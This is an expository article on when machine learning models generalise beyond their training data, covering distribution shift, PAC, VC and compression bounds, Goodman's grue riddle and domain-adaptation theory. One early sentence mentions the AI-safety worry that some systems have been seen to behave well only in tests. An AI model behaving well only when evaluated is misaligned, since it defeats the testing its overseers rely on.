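# When machine learning models can be trusted beyond their training data: theory, evidence and the philosophy of extrapolation

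## What it means for a learned model to generalise and to extrapolate

In machine learning, a model generalises when it succeeds on cases that were not among its training examples. An email filter trained on last year's messages generalises if it sorts tomorrow's correctly. Statisticians and computer scientists have a well-developed theory for new cases that come from the same source as the training examples. They have much less theory for cases from other sources, though people routinely train a model in one place and year and use it in another. A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for inputs of a kind that its training data could not have contained. Philosophers of science also use "extrapolation" to mean applying a finding from a studied population to a different one.

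The question matters in medicine, science and AI safety. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic to score patients' risk of sepsis, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a finding that it did "substantially worse" in use than Epic had claimed. Other medical models have learned to use the annotations in the margins of scans. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) gives this as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the setting of use. Scientists know the general problem as one of external validity, the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry to laboratory experiments, whose highly controlled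 conditions are unlike the world outside. In AI safety, the concern is that people have seen some systems behave well only in tests. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) counts the problem as central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, each example is a pair $(X, Y)$, where $X$ is an input, such as the text of an email, and $Y$ is its label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The theory assumes that the pairs are independent random draws from one probability distribution $P$, the training distribution. A learning algorithm searches a set of candidate functions from inputs to labels, called the hypothesis class, and returns one function $f$, the model. For a neural network, the hypothesis class contains every function the network can compute with some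 setting of its adjustable numbers.

The training error of $f$ is the share of the examples that $f$ labels wrongly, and anyone can count it. The expected error is the probability that $f$ mislabels a fresh draw:

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}[f(X) \neq Y].$$

Nobody can count that, so one has to estimate it, and the training error is an optimistic estimate because the algorithm chose $f$ for its success on the training examples. Grote and colleagues illustrate the danger with curves. Moving one data point hardly changes a fitted straight line but may greatly change a fifth-degree polynomial. A deep network trained on white noise will overfit, meaning that it will fit the training sample very well but fail on all later data.

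The usual remedy is a held-out test set. The developer splits the data at random, chooses $f$ using one part and counts its errors on the other. Since the held-out examples played no part in the choice, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the expected error. With 10,000 of them, the chance that the estimate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws). This guarantee no longer holds if the developer adjusts the model after seeing the score and tests it again on the same examples, so strictly speaking a test set can be used only once. Holding out examples also leaves fewer to learn from.

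All of this concerns only the training distribution, $P$. A random split produces two samples from $P$, so the held-out score measures in-distribution generalisation, which is good performance on new cases from $P$. The terms are confusing because the "test distribution", $Q$, is the distribution of the cases the model is used on, and an ordinary "test set" usually does not come from it. Gruber and colleagues avoid this confusion by speaking of deployment data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on cases from a $Q$ that differs from $P$.

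### Covariate shift and concept shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. A joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how probable each label is given that input. A shift can change either factor.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities, plus some elephants and giraffes from a zoo, and then uses it on her safari pictures. Giraffes are now far more frequent, but a picture of a giraffe should still be labelled "giraffe". In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. As the COVID-19 virus mutated, many of its initial symptoms lost their predictive value, so the correct label for the same description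 of a patient changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) gives an extreme case, a two-label task in which each label's probability becomes one minus what it was. The better a model has learned the old task, the worse it will do on the new one.

Whether covariate shift or concept shift is more common seems to depend on where the labels come from. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is more common in image data, because people label pictures consistently, and concept shift is more common in tables of records, because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a finding that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real cases. But people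 do not always label consistently. Gruber and colleagues note that experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of the occupation codes they assigned to the same survey answers, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model fitted to one institute's codes would therefore face a concept shift if it were applied at another, even if the people surveyed did not change.

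Real shifts are usually mixtures. Cai and colleagues take a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Fitted to West Virginia, it is right about 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To apportion the nine lost points they introduce a third distribution over inputs, $S$, which favours the kinds of people common in both states. Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on people of description $x$ in West Virginia and $R_Q(x)$ for the same in Maryland. The increase in loss is then

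$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may help. The middle term is concept shift, where people with the same description have different chances of having a job in the two states, and the developer needs new labels or additional variables. The last bracket covers people whose descriptions are rare or absent in West Virginia, and the developer should survey them. By the paper's own account, the division between the first and last brackets is partly arbitrary. The decomposition needs $S$ because $R_P(x)$ exists only for descriptions that occur in West Virginia, so for any other description the data contain no old relation to compare with the new one.

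### Rare cases and cases never seen

The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. A shift within the support of the training distribution $P$ makes rare cases common. Suppose one training photograph in a thousand shows a wolf, and the model calls every wolf a dog. This fault adds only 0.1 percentage points to the expected error, so it is easy to miss. If half the test photographs show wolves, it adds 50 points. That is a severe failure, but a larger sample from the training distribution would have contained plenty of wolves. Aaronson and colleagues formalise this idea using the lowest ratio, across events, of training probability to test probability. If that ratio is above zero and the hypothesis class has limited richness, a large enough training sample can compensate for the shift.

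A shift outside the support puts probability on inputs to which $P$ gives none, and prediction on those inputs is extrapolation in the strict sense. The photographer's zoo giraffes are rare cases, but a zebra appears in none of her training pictures. If the training distribution gives zebras no probability, drawing more pictures from it will never produce one. The last bracket in the employment example groups rare and unseen cases together. This is fine for a diagnostic tool, but a theory has to distinguish them, because there are no training frequencies outside the support on which to base a theorem.

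In practice, the edge of the training distribution's support is hard to locate. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes images whose brightness changes gradually. At the second level of change, a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly, and no particular level marks where the images become "out of distribution". At the extreme, no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes. Any positive result therefore has to assume something about the kind and degree of the shift.

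### Two rules that fit the same photographs

An example from Aaronson and colleagues shows how little training data determine about a model's behaviour outside their support. A neural network is trained to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. A new photograph in which that pixel is yellow lies outside the support of the training data.

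Let $x$ be 0 if the image shows a cat and 1 if it shows a dog, a fact that the network has to work out from the image as a whole. Let $y$ be 0 if the top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network may have learned either of these rules:

- Rule A: answer $x$.
- Rule B: answer $x \oplus y$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1.

Put in words, rule B agrees with rule A while the pixel is red and reverses the answer when the pixel is yellow.

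| Animal | Top-left pixel | Occurs in training? | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Never | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Never | Dog | Cat |

Both rules have zero error on the training set and on a held-out test set of any size, because the test pixels are red too. On yellow-pixel images they always disagree, and rule B is always wrong. Nothing about cats or dogs has changed, so this is pure covariate shift. A rule with perfect accuracy on the training distribution can therefore have anywhere from 0% to 100% accuracy on the shifted one.

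Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail like this, but they object that the theory cannot explain why it doesn't. According to the learning theory of the 1980s, a rule consistent with enough examples will do well on further draws from the same distribution. Both rules meet this guarantee, and a network can represent them about equally easily. Even with the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class fixed, the outcome depends on which rule the algorithm favours by default.

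A few yellow-pixel photographs would eliminate rule B but not solve the problem, because other features will also have been constant in training. If $k$ two-valued features were constant, each subset of them defines a different rule, which reverses the answer whenever an odd number of features in the subset differ from their training values. All $2^k$ rules are perfect on the training data. With twenty such features, there are more than a million rules.

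### Goodman's riddle

Calling rule B needlessly complicated is not enough to reject it, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman had already explained. *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) presents the first form of his riddle. Someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day, and every marble is red. We expect the hundredth to be red. Goodman then defines "S" to apply to a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also S, so if a run of S marbles supports the prediction of another S marble, the hundredth should not be red. Goodman was criticising Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others who were trying to define when evidence confirms a prediction. Under their definitions, the evidence confirmed both predictions. He added that the definition of "S" does not need a date, because it could single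 out marble number 100 by name instead.

The famous version comes from his later book, *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (fourth edition, 1983). A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. No emerald has to change colour. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" contradict each other about the first emerald examined afterwards. Like the top-left pixel, the time of examination has one value throughout the evidence and another in the case to be predicted. Goodman wrote of regularities that "you can find them anywhere".

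"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a time, but whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words are basic. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" the contrived word. The same symmetry holds for the photographs. If $z = x \oplus y$ is the basic feature, rule B is simply $z$, and rule A becomes $z \oplus y$, which has to mention the pixel. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the vocabulary used to state them.

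So the data alone do not determine which rule a learner adopts. The choice also depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function to another that fits the training data equally well. To choose between such rules, Goodman appealed to linguistic practice, specifically the words people have actually used to describe and anticipate the world. Aaronson and colleagues propose a preference for rules that depend on few features. This preference selects rule A if the features are the animal and the pixel, but rule B if they are $z$ and $y$, so their account assumes that the learner receives the world already divided into distinguished features. A bias also has to suit the world in which people use the model. Rule A succeeds on yellow-pixel photographs because the colour of a corner pixel normally has nothing to do with how people label the animal. With exactly the same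 training data, rule B would be correct if the owner of the photographs had used a yellow pixel to flag images with deliberately swapped labels.

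## Theorems for test data from the same distribution

A held-out test set measures a function's accuracy only after someone has chosen the function, and the score does not explain why training produced a good one. Learning theorists of the 1980s, among them Leslie Valiant, wanted a guarantee based on the training examples. They asked how confident one can be that a function that labels all $m$ examples correctly will do well on fresh draws from the training distribution $P$. Under their "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, the function's expected error is small with high probability over the draw of the training sample.

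### Counting the hypotheses

Let $H$ be a hypothesis class containing a finite number of functions, $|H|$. Choose a tolerable error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerable probability $\delta$ of drawing a misleading sample. If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in $H$ that fits all $m$ examples has expected error at most $\varepsilon$. The proof is short.

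1. Take one bad function, meaning one with expected error above $\varepsilon$. It labels a random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it labels $m$ independent examples correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. $H$ contains at most $|H|$ bad functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the probability that any bad function fits the whole sample is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
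3. This is at most $\delta$ when $\varepsilon m \ge \ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, work through the first step for a single function. They point out that this is not enough because the algorithm picks its function after looking at the data, so the function is not independent of the sample. The union bound solves this problem by covering every function the algorithm could have picked.

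The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from $P$, that fresh cases also come from $P$, and that someone fixed $H$ before seeing the data. It assumes nothing about the shape of $P$ or about which of the fitting functions the algorithm returns. Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only before the sample is drawn. The sample actually drawn may be unrepresentative, and then the theorem doesn't limit the error on fresh cases.

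Suppose that 100 bits are enough to write down any function in the class, so that $|H| = 2^{100}$, and let $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. Then $\ln|H|$ is 69.3 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6, so the theorem requires $73.9/0.01$, or about 7,400 examples. This is few for a class of more than $10^{30}$ functions, because the number required depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

A neural network with one million parameters (adjustable numbers) of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the theorem requires about 2.2 billion examples. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. If we put $m = 50{,}000$ into the formula and solve for $\varepsilon$, the upper bound on the probability of an error is 444, which is uninformative because a probability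 cannot exceed 1. With 50,000 images and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the theorem's guarantee holds only for classes whose functions can be specified with at most about 714 bits, or 22 parameters.

Often no function in $H$ fits every example. In that case one can replace step 1 with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error of every function in $H$ then exceeds its training error by at most

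$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The square root makes precision expensive. For the class of $2^{100}$ functions, getting this gap down to one percentage point takes about 370,000 examples.

### The VC version

Counting functions fails for infinite classes, even very simple ones. The class of rules "answer yes if $x$ is at least $t$" has infinitely many thresholds $t$, but on $m$ different points these rules produce only $m+1$ different labellings, and the proof can count labellings instead of functions. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. For the threshold rules it is 1, because no threshold gives "yes" to the lower of two points and "no" to the higher. Sauer's lemma shows that a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ labellings of $m$ points. This bound grows roughly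 like $m^d$, far more slowly than $2^m$, the number of possible labellings.

Aaronson and colleagues state the resulting theorem, which Blumer and others proved in 1989. Suppose the correct rule belongs to $H$. For some constant $C$, if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\, d}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in $H$ that fits the sample has expected error at most $\varepsilon$.

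A linear rule with $d$ coefficients has VC dimension $d$, and Hardt and Recht note that the dimension also grows with the number of parameters for many other families. For such families, the bound is useless once the parameters outnumber the examples. But Vapnik showed that limiting the length of a linear rule's coefficient vector can cap the VC dimension at a value that does not depend on the number of coefficients. The number of parameters is therefore not the only possible measure of a class's richness, and much later research has aimed to find a better one.

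### Networks that fit random labels

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. On the bounds above they have no right to generalise, and they do. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the puzzle hard to avoid. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. The results for a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network with 1.65 million parameters, were these:

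| Labels | Weight decay and random cropping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 photographs with random labels. It memorised all the labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The network also fitted its training data perfectly when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

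The VC bound depends on the class, the number of examples and $\delta$, which were the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training error and expected error was about 90 percentage points, so any bound that is valid in both cases must be at least that large, even though the gap with true labels was only 11 to 14 points. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels, and to uniform stability, the most that changing one training example can alter the loss. Weight decay and cropping, two standard precautions against overfitting, cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels either, since the network did nearly as well without them.

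Held-out images establish the 86% score to within a point or two, and *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses validation data to derive numerically tight guarantees for deep networks. But researchers still lacked a reason to expect such a score before measuring it.

The bounds so far rest on uniform convergence, which means that they limit the gap for all functions in a class at once. One response was to use a smaller class. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the training loss. It probably reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, so a bound on that part alone might be small. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested bounds of this sort on five-layer networks that learned to read handwritten digits. Doubling the training data cut the test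 error by about a quarter but raised two leading bounds by about 60%, because the bounds depend on the size of the trained weights, which grew with the data. This problem was less severe when the network processed more examples at each step.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a stronger result for constructed settings, one of them a plain linear classifier, in which gradient descent finds functions with expected error at most $\varepsilon$. Even when they applied uniform convergence to those functions alone, the bound was nearly $1-\varepsilon$ or more, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound is this large because, for a typical sample, some function in the set errs on nearly every example in it, despite rarely erring on fresh draws. Gradient descent learned that function from a different sample, so it never produces this pairing of function and sample, but a uniform bound must cover it.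 The proofs concern only constructed cases and leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They nevertheless gave theorists a reason to look for other explanations, though *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found none satisfactory.

### Paying for functions by their length

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that any rethinking was necessary. He argues that suitable bounds had existed for decades but that too few researchers knew about them.

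The simplest of these bounds comes from a small change to the union bound. The original proof in effect gives every function an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. One can instead give each function $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, fixed before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and let $h$ use the share $\delta\,\pi(h)$. The shares still add up to at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

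$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ is the training error. The size of the class has disappeared from the bound, and only the weight of the chosen function matters. Equal weights of $1/|H|$ give back the earlier result.

The weights can come from a compression code fixed in advance. If a function compresses to $C$ bits in that code, $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a network that makes no errors on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 4,000 bits has an expected error of at most 17%, however many parameters it had during training. For a network that has memorised random labels, the bound comes to 107%, because each label carries 3.3 bits and no code can store a typical set of 50,000 in much less than 166,000 bits. This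 bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the VC bound does not. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and others of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of an actual model with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% probability.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution $\rho$ over functions. The complexity term in the bound becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, which measures how far $\rho$ has moved from the prior weights $\pi$. If $\pi$ is uniform over $2^{100}$ functions and $\rho$ is uniform over $2^{60}$ of them that all do well, this term is 40 bits, compared with 100 bits for a single function. The term is therefore smaller for solutions that still do well after small changes to their parameters.

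Extending the bound above to language models took further work, because it assumes that the loss has an upper limit and that the examples are independent. A language model's usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), has no upper limit, and neighbouring tokens in a document depend on one another. Wilson cites adaptations by Lotfi, Finzi and others that handle both problems and give informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. He also reports that recent bounds tighten as models grow, because larger networks can take up less space after training than smaller ones. Such a bound limits the average loss on text from the training source, but it does not guarantee that the model will answer a user's question correctly.

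Nagarajan and Kolter objected that the numerically small bounds then available applied only to a compressed, randomised or otherwise altered version of the network. Wilson answers that newer bounds also apply to ordinary trained networks. But Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their constructed settings, so a network can generalise well even when no such bound shows it. Compression bounds are also computed after training, so they show that the network reached a simple solution but not why training led there. Wilson says it is an open question why larger models compress more strongly.

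### Why training finds simple functions

The answer is clear for linear models. Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and target 2. The weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(10,-8)$ all fit. Gradient descent starting from $(0,0)$ changes the weights only by multiples of the training input, so it stops at $(1,1)$, the shortest weight vector that fits. Such an unstated preference is usually called implicit bias. Hardt and Recht show that this happens for linear models in general, and they derive a bound that depends on the lengths of the inputs and of the weight vector, not on the number of weights. They add that a general theory for problems like deep networks, where the loss surface has many valleys, "remains elusive".

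Wilson doubts that the optimiser is the main cause. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He attributes this to simple solutions filling much more of the parameter space than complex ones, so that almost any search will find one. If so, the preference for simple solutions comes from how the architecture maps parameters to functions.

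Wilson also argues that the phenomenon is not special to networks. His example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_jx^j$ of order 150, fitted with the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$ so that the coefficients of higher powers are penalized more heavily. The polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it also fits pure noise. On three test problems, a 15th-order version did as well as or better than an ordinary quadratic and an ordinary 15th-order polynomial for every size of training set. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some functions over others that doesn't exclude any function in the class.

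This seems right, and it makes it unsurprising that a flexible model can generalise, but it does not predict how well a particular network will do on a particular task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) aim for such predictions in their position paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept that deep learning is biased towards simple functions that generalise well, and write that the remaining work is to specify how training produces this bias. They expect the answer to depend on properties of natural data. They want accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case bounds, and they call the emerging field "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics.

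Their best case on generalisation is the linearised network. If training moves the parameters $\theta$ only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, the network is close to

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0),$$

which is linear in the parameters. With squared error and small steps, one can then solve for the final function. Given the structure of the input data, theorists can predict the average test error on any target function, and Simon and colleagues show such predictions matching experiments. But a linearised network does not develop new internal features, as real ones do, and the theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need. For fully nonlinear networks there are many solved special cases and, by the paper's own account, no unified framework. Its title is a forecast.

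### No free lunch

Simon and colleagues bring in natural data because no learner is better than any other on average over all possible problems, as David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems showed in 1996. For example, three yes-or-no features make eight possible inputs, and there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them. If a learner sees the correct labels of six inputs, four labellings are still possible, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, its average number of mistakes over the four labellings is exactly one, so a sophisticated algorithm does no better than a coin toss.

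This does not contradict the PAC theorem. Let $H$ contain every labelling of $N$ inputs, so that $\ln|H| = N\ln 2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem then requires more than $69N$ examples, or over 69 for each input. Reducing that number takes a smaller class or unequal weights, and the theorem provides neither. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. A sceptic may conclude that every learning algorithm is equally unjustified. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2021) reply that many standard algorithms are meant to work from both data and a model class supplied by the user. Such an algorithm is justified relative to that class, because it will do nearly as well as the best function in it, but whether any function in the class is good depends on the world.

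The success of deep learning suggests that real data have regularities that learners can exploit. Simon and colleagues list some that very different kinds of data share, such as power laws in the frequencies of words and in the spectra of images and sounds. Wilson thinks that natural data and neural networks are both biased towards functions with short descriptions. If so, averaging uniformly over all labellings poorly represents the problems learners will face. But the claim that real data have such regularities is empirical, and people have checked it mostly on the kinds of data they already had.

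### Changing a function where the training distribution has no probability

Even if this theory were complete and could be used to calculate any trained network's expected error on $P$ exactly, it would not determine the network's error outside the support of $P$.

Let $h$ be a function that fits the sample, and let $Z$ be a region of inputs with probability zero under $P$. Define $h'$ to agree with $h$ everywhere except in $Z$, where it gives the opposite answer, and suppose that $H$ contains both. Then, with probability one, every term of the VC bound is the same for both functions. They have the same training error because the sample contains no input from $Z$, and the same expected error because $Z$ contributes nothing to it. The values of $m$, $\delta$ and $d$ do not depend on which function is chosen. Yet one function can be always right in $Z$ and the other always wrong, as with the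 two rules for photographs with a red corner pixel.

Compression bounds can be slightly higher for $h'$ than for $h$, because $h'$ may take more bits to write down. If the reversal adds 100 bits, the bound for the 4,000-bit network rises from 16.7% to 16.9%. But $h$ and $h'$ have exactly the same expected error on $P$, so any bound proved for $h$, including the 16.7% one, also holds for $h'$. A learner that prefers short descriptions may well choose $h$, but the theorem gives no reason to think that $h$ is the correct choice in $Z$.

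A theory of training dynamics that predicted the whole learned function would also predict the network's answers in $Z$. But we would also need the correct labels in $Z$ to know whether those answers are right, and $P$ does not determine those labels. Hardt and Recht say that their account of generalisation leaves out extrapolation, and they warn that overparameterised models that do well on the training distribution can fail badly after small changes in the environment. A theorem about performance in $Z$ needs a further premise that connects cases in $Z$ to the training cases.

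## Theorems that compare the training and test distributions

The most common assumption is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. If the training data also contain every kind of test case, a developer can correct for the shift by giving some training examples more weight than others.

### Reweighting the training data

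Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the training images and 50% of the test images, and a classifier gets 2% of day images and 20% of night images wrong. Its expected error on the training distribution $P$ is $0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 2.18\%$. On the test distribution $Q$ it is $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%$.

A developer can estimate the 11% without any labelled test images. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ under $P$ and $Q$, and let $R(x)$ be the probability that the classifier $f$ mislabels $x$, which is the same in both settings under covariate shift. Then

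$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)R(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,R(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each case has weight $q(x)/p(x)$. A night image has weight $0.50/0.01 = 50$, and a day image has weight $0.50/0.99$, or about 0.51. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The developer can use the same weights during training, so that a mistake on a night image counts 99 times as much as one on a day image.

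Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 10,000 training images contains only about 100 night images, and half of the estimate depends on them. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size, meaning the number of unweighted examples that would give the same precision, as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the effective sample size is $10{,}000^2/252{,}525$, or about 396. If only one training image in 10,000 showed a night scene, its weight would be 5,000 and the effective sample size would be about four.

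If night images have probability zero in training, their weight is infinite and the method fails. The weighted average then includes only day images and comes to 1%, but the true test error could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, depending on the classifier's error rate on the unlabelled night images.

Even within the support, the example is unusually easy because it has only two kinds of image. Real photographs almost never repeat, so a developer has to estimate the weights with another model. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are easier to collect than labelled ones. Reweighting also helps less with a large network that fits every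 training image, because such a network has zero weighted error whatever the weights are.

### A bound that does not need overlapping supports

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced the ratio of probabilities with a measure of distance that depends on the hypothesis class $H$. Their bound covers every function $h$ in $H$:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

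The discrepancy $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference that a change from $P$ to $Q$ can make to how often two functions in the class disagree:

$$d(P,Q) \;=\; 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_P[h \neq h'] - \Pr_Q[h \neq h']\Big|.$$

It lies between 0 and 2. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g)$ that any single function $g$ in $H$ achieves, and $g^*$ is the function that achieves it. The proof takes four steps.

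1. If $h$ mislabels a test case, either $g^*$ mislabels it too or the two functions disagree on it. So $\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_Q(g^*) + \Pr_Q[h \neq g^*]$.
2. By the definition of the discrepancy, $\Pr_Q[h \neq g^*] \le \Pr_P[h \neq g^*] + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$.
3. Whenever $h$ and $g^*$ disagree on a training case, at least one of them is wrong. So $\Pr_P[h \neq g^*] \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_P(g^*)$.
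4. Substituting these inequalities into the first gives the bound, since the two errors of $g^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

The discrepancy can be small even when $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, provided that functions in $H$ cannot exploit the difference. Estimating it requires no labels. One mixes unlabelled inputs from both distributions and trains a classifier to tell which distribution each input came from. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that the discrepancy between the samples can essentially be calculated from the error of the best such classifier, with a lower error meaning a larger discrepancy. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so people use an approximation in practice. The theorem also adds a correction to the bound for sampling error, which is about 20 percentage points for a class of VC dimension 10, with 100,000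 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence.

Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test distribution. Concept shift enters the bound through $\lambda$, because if people label the same inputs differently in the two settings, no single function does well in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the bound "not a magic transfer theorem". As $H$ grows, $\lambda$ falls or stays the same, while the discrepancy rises or stays the same.

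The bound is often loose. In the photograph example, if two functions in $H$ disagree on night images and nowhere else, half the discrepancy is $0.50 - 0.01 = 0.49$. The bound on the test error is then at least 51%, while the true error is 11%.

The bound is even worse in the red-pixel example. Rule A, which looks only at the animal, and rule B agree on every training image and disagree on every yellow-pixel image. If all the test images have a yellow pixel, half the discrepancy is 1, its maximum, and the bound permits an error of 100% for rule A, which makes no mistakes. Aaronson and colleagues fairly object that a small discrepancy is far too strong a condition, which practical cases almost never meet. But no proof could improve the bound here, because it has to hold for every function in $H$, and rule B, which also has zero error on $P$, is wrong on every test image.

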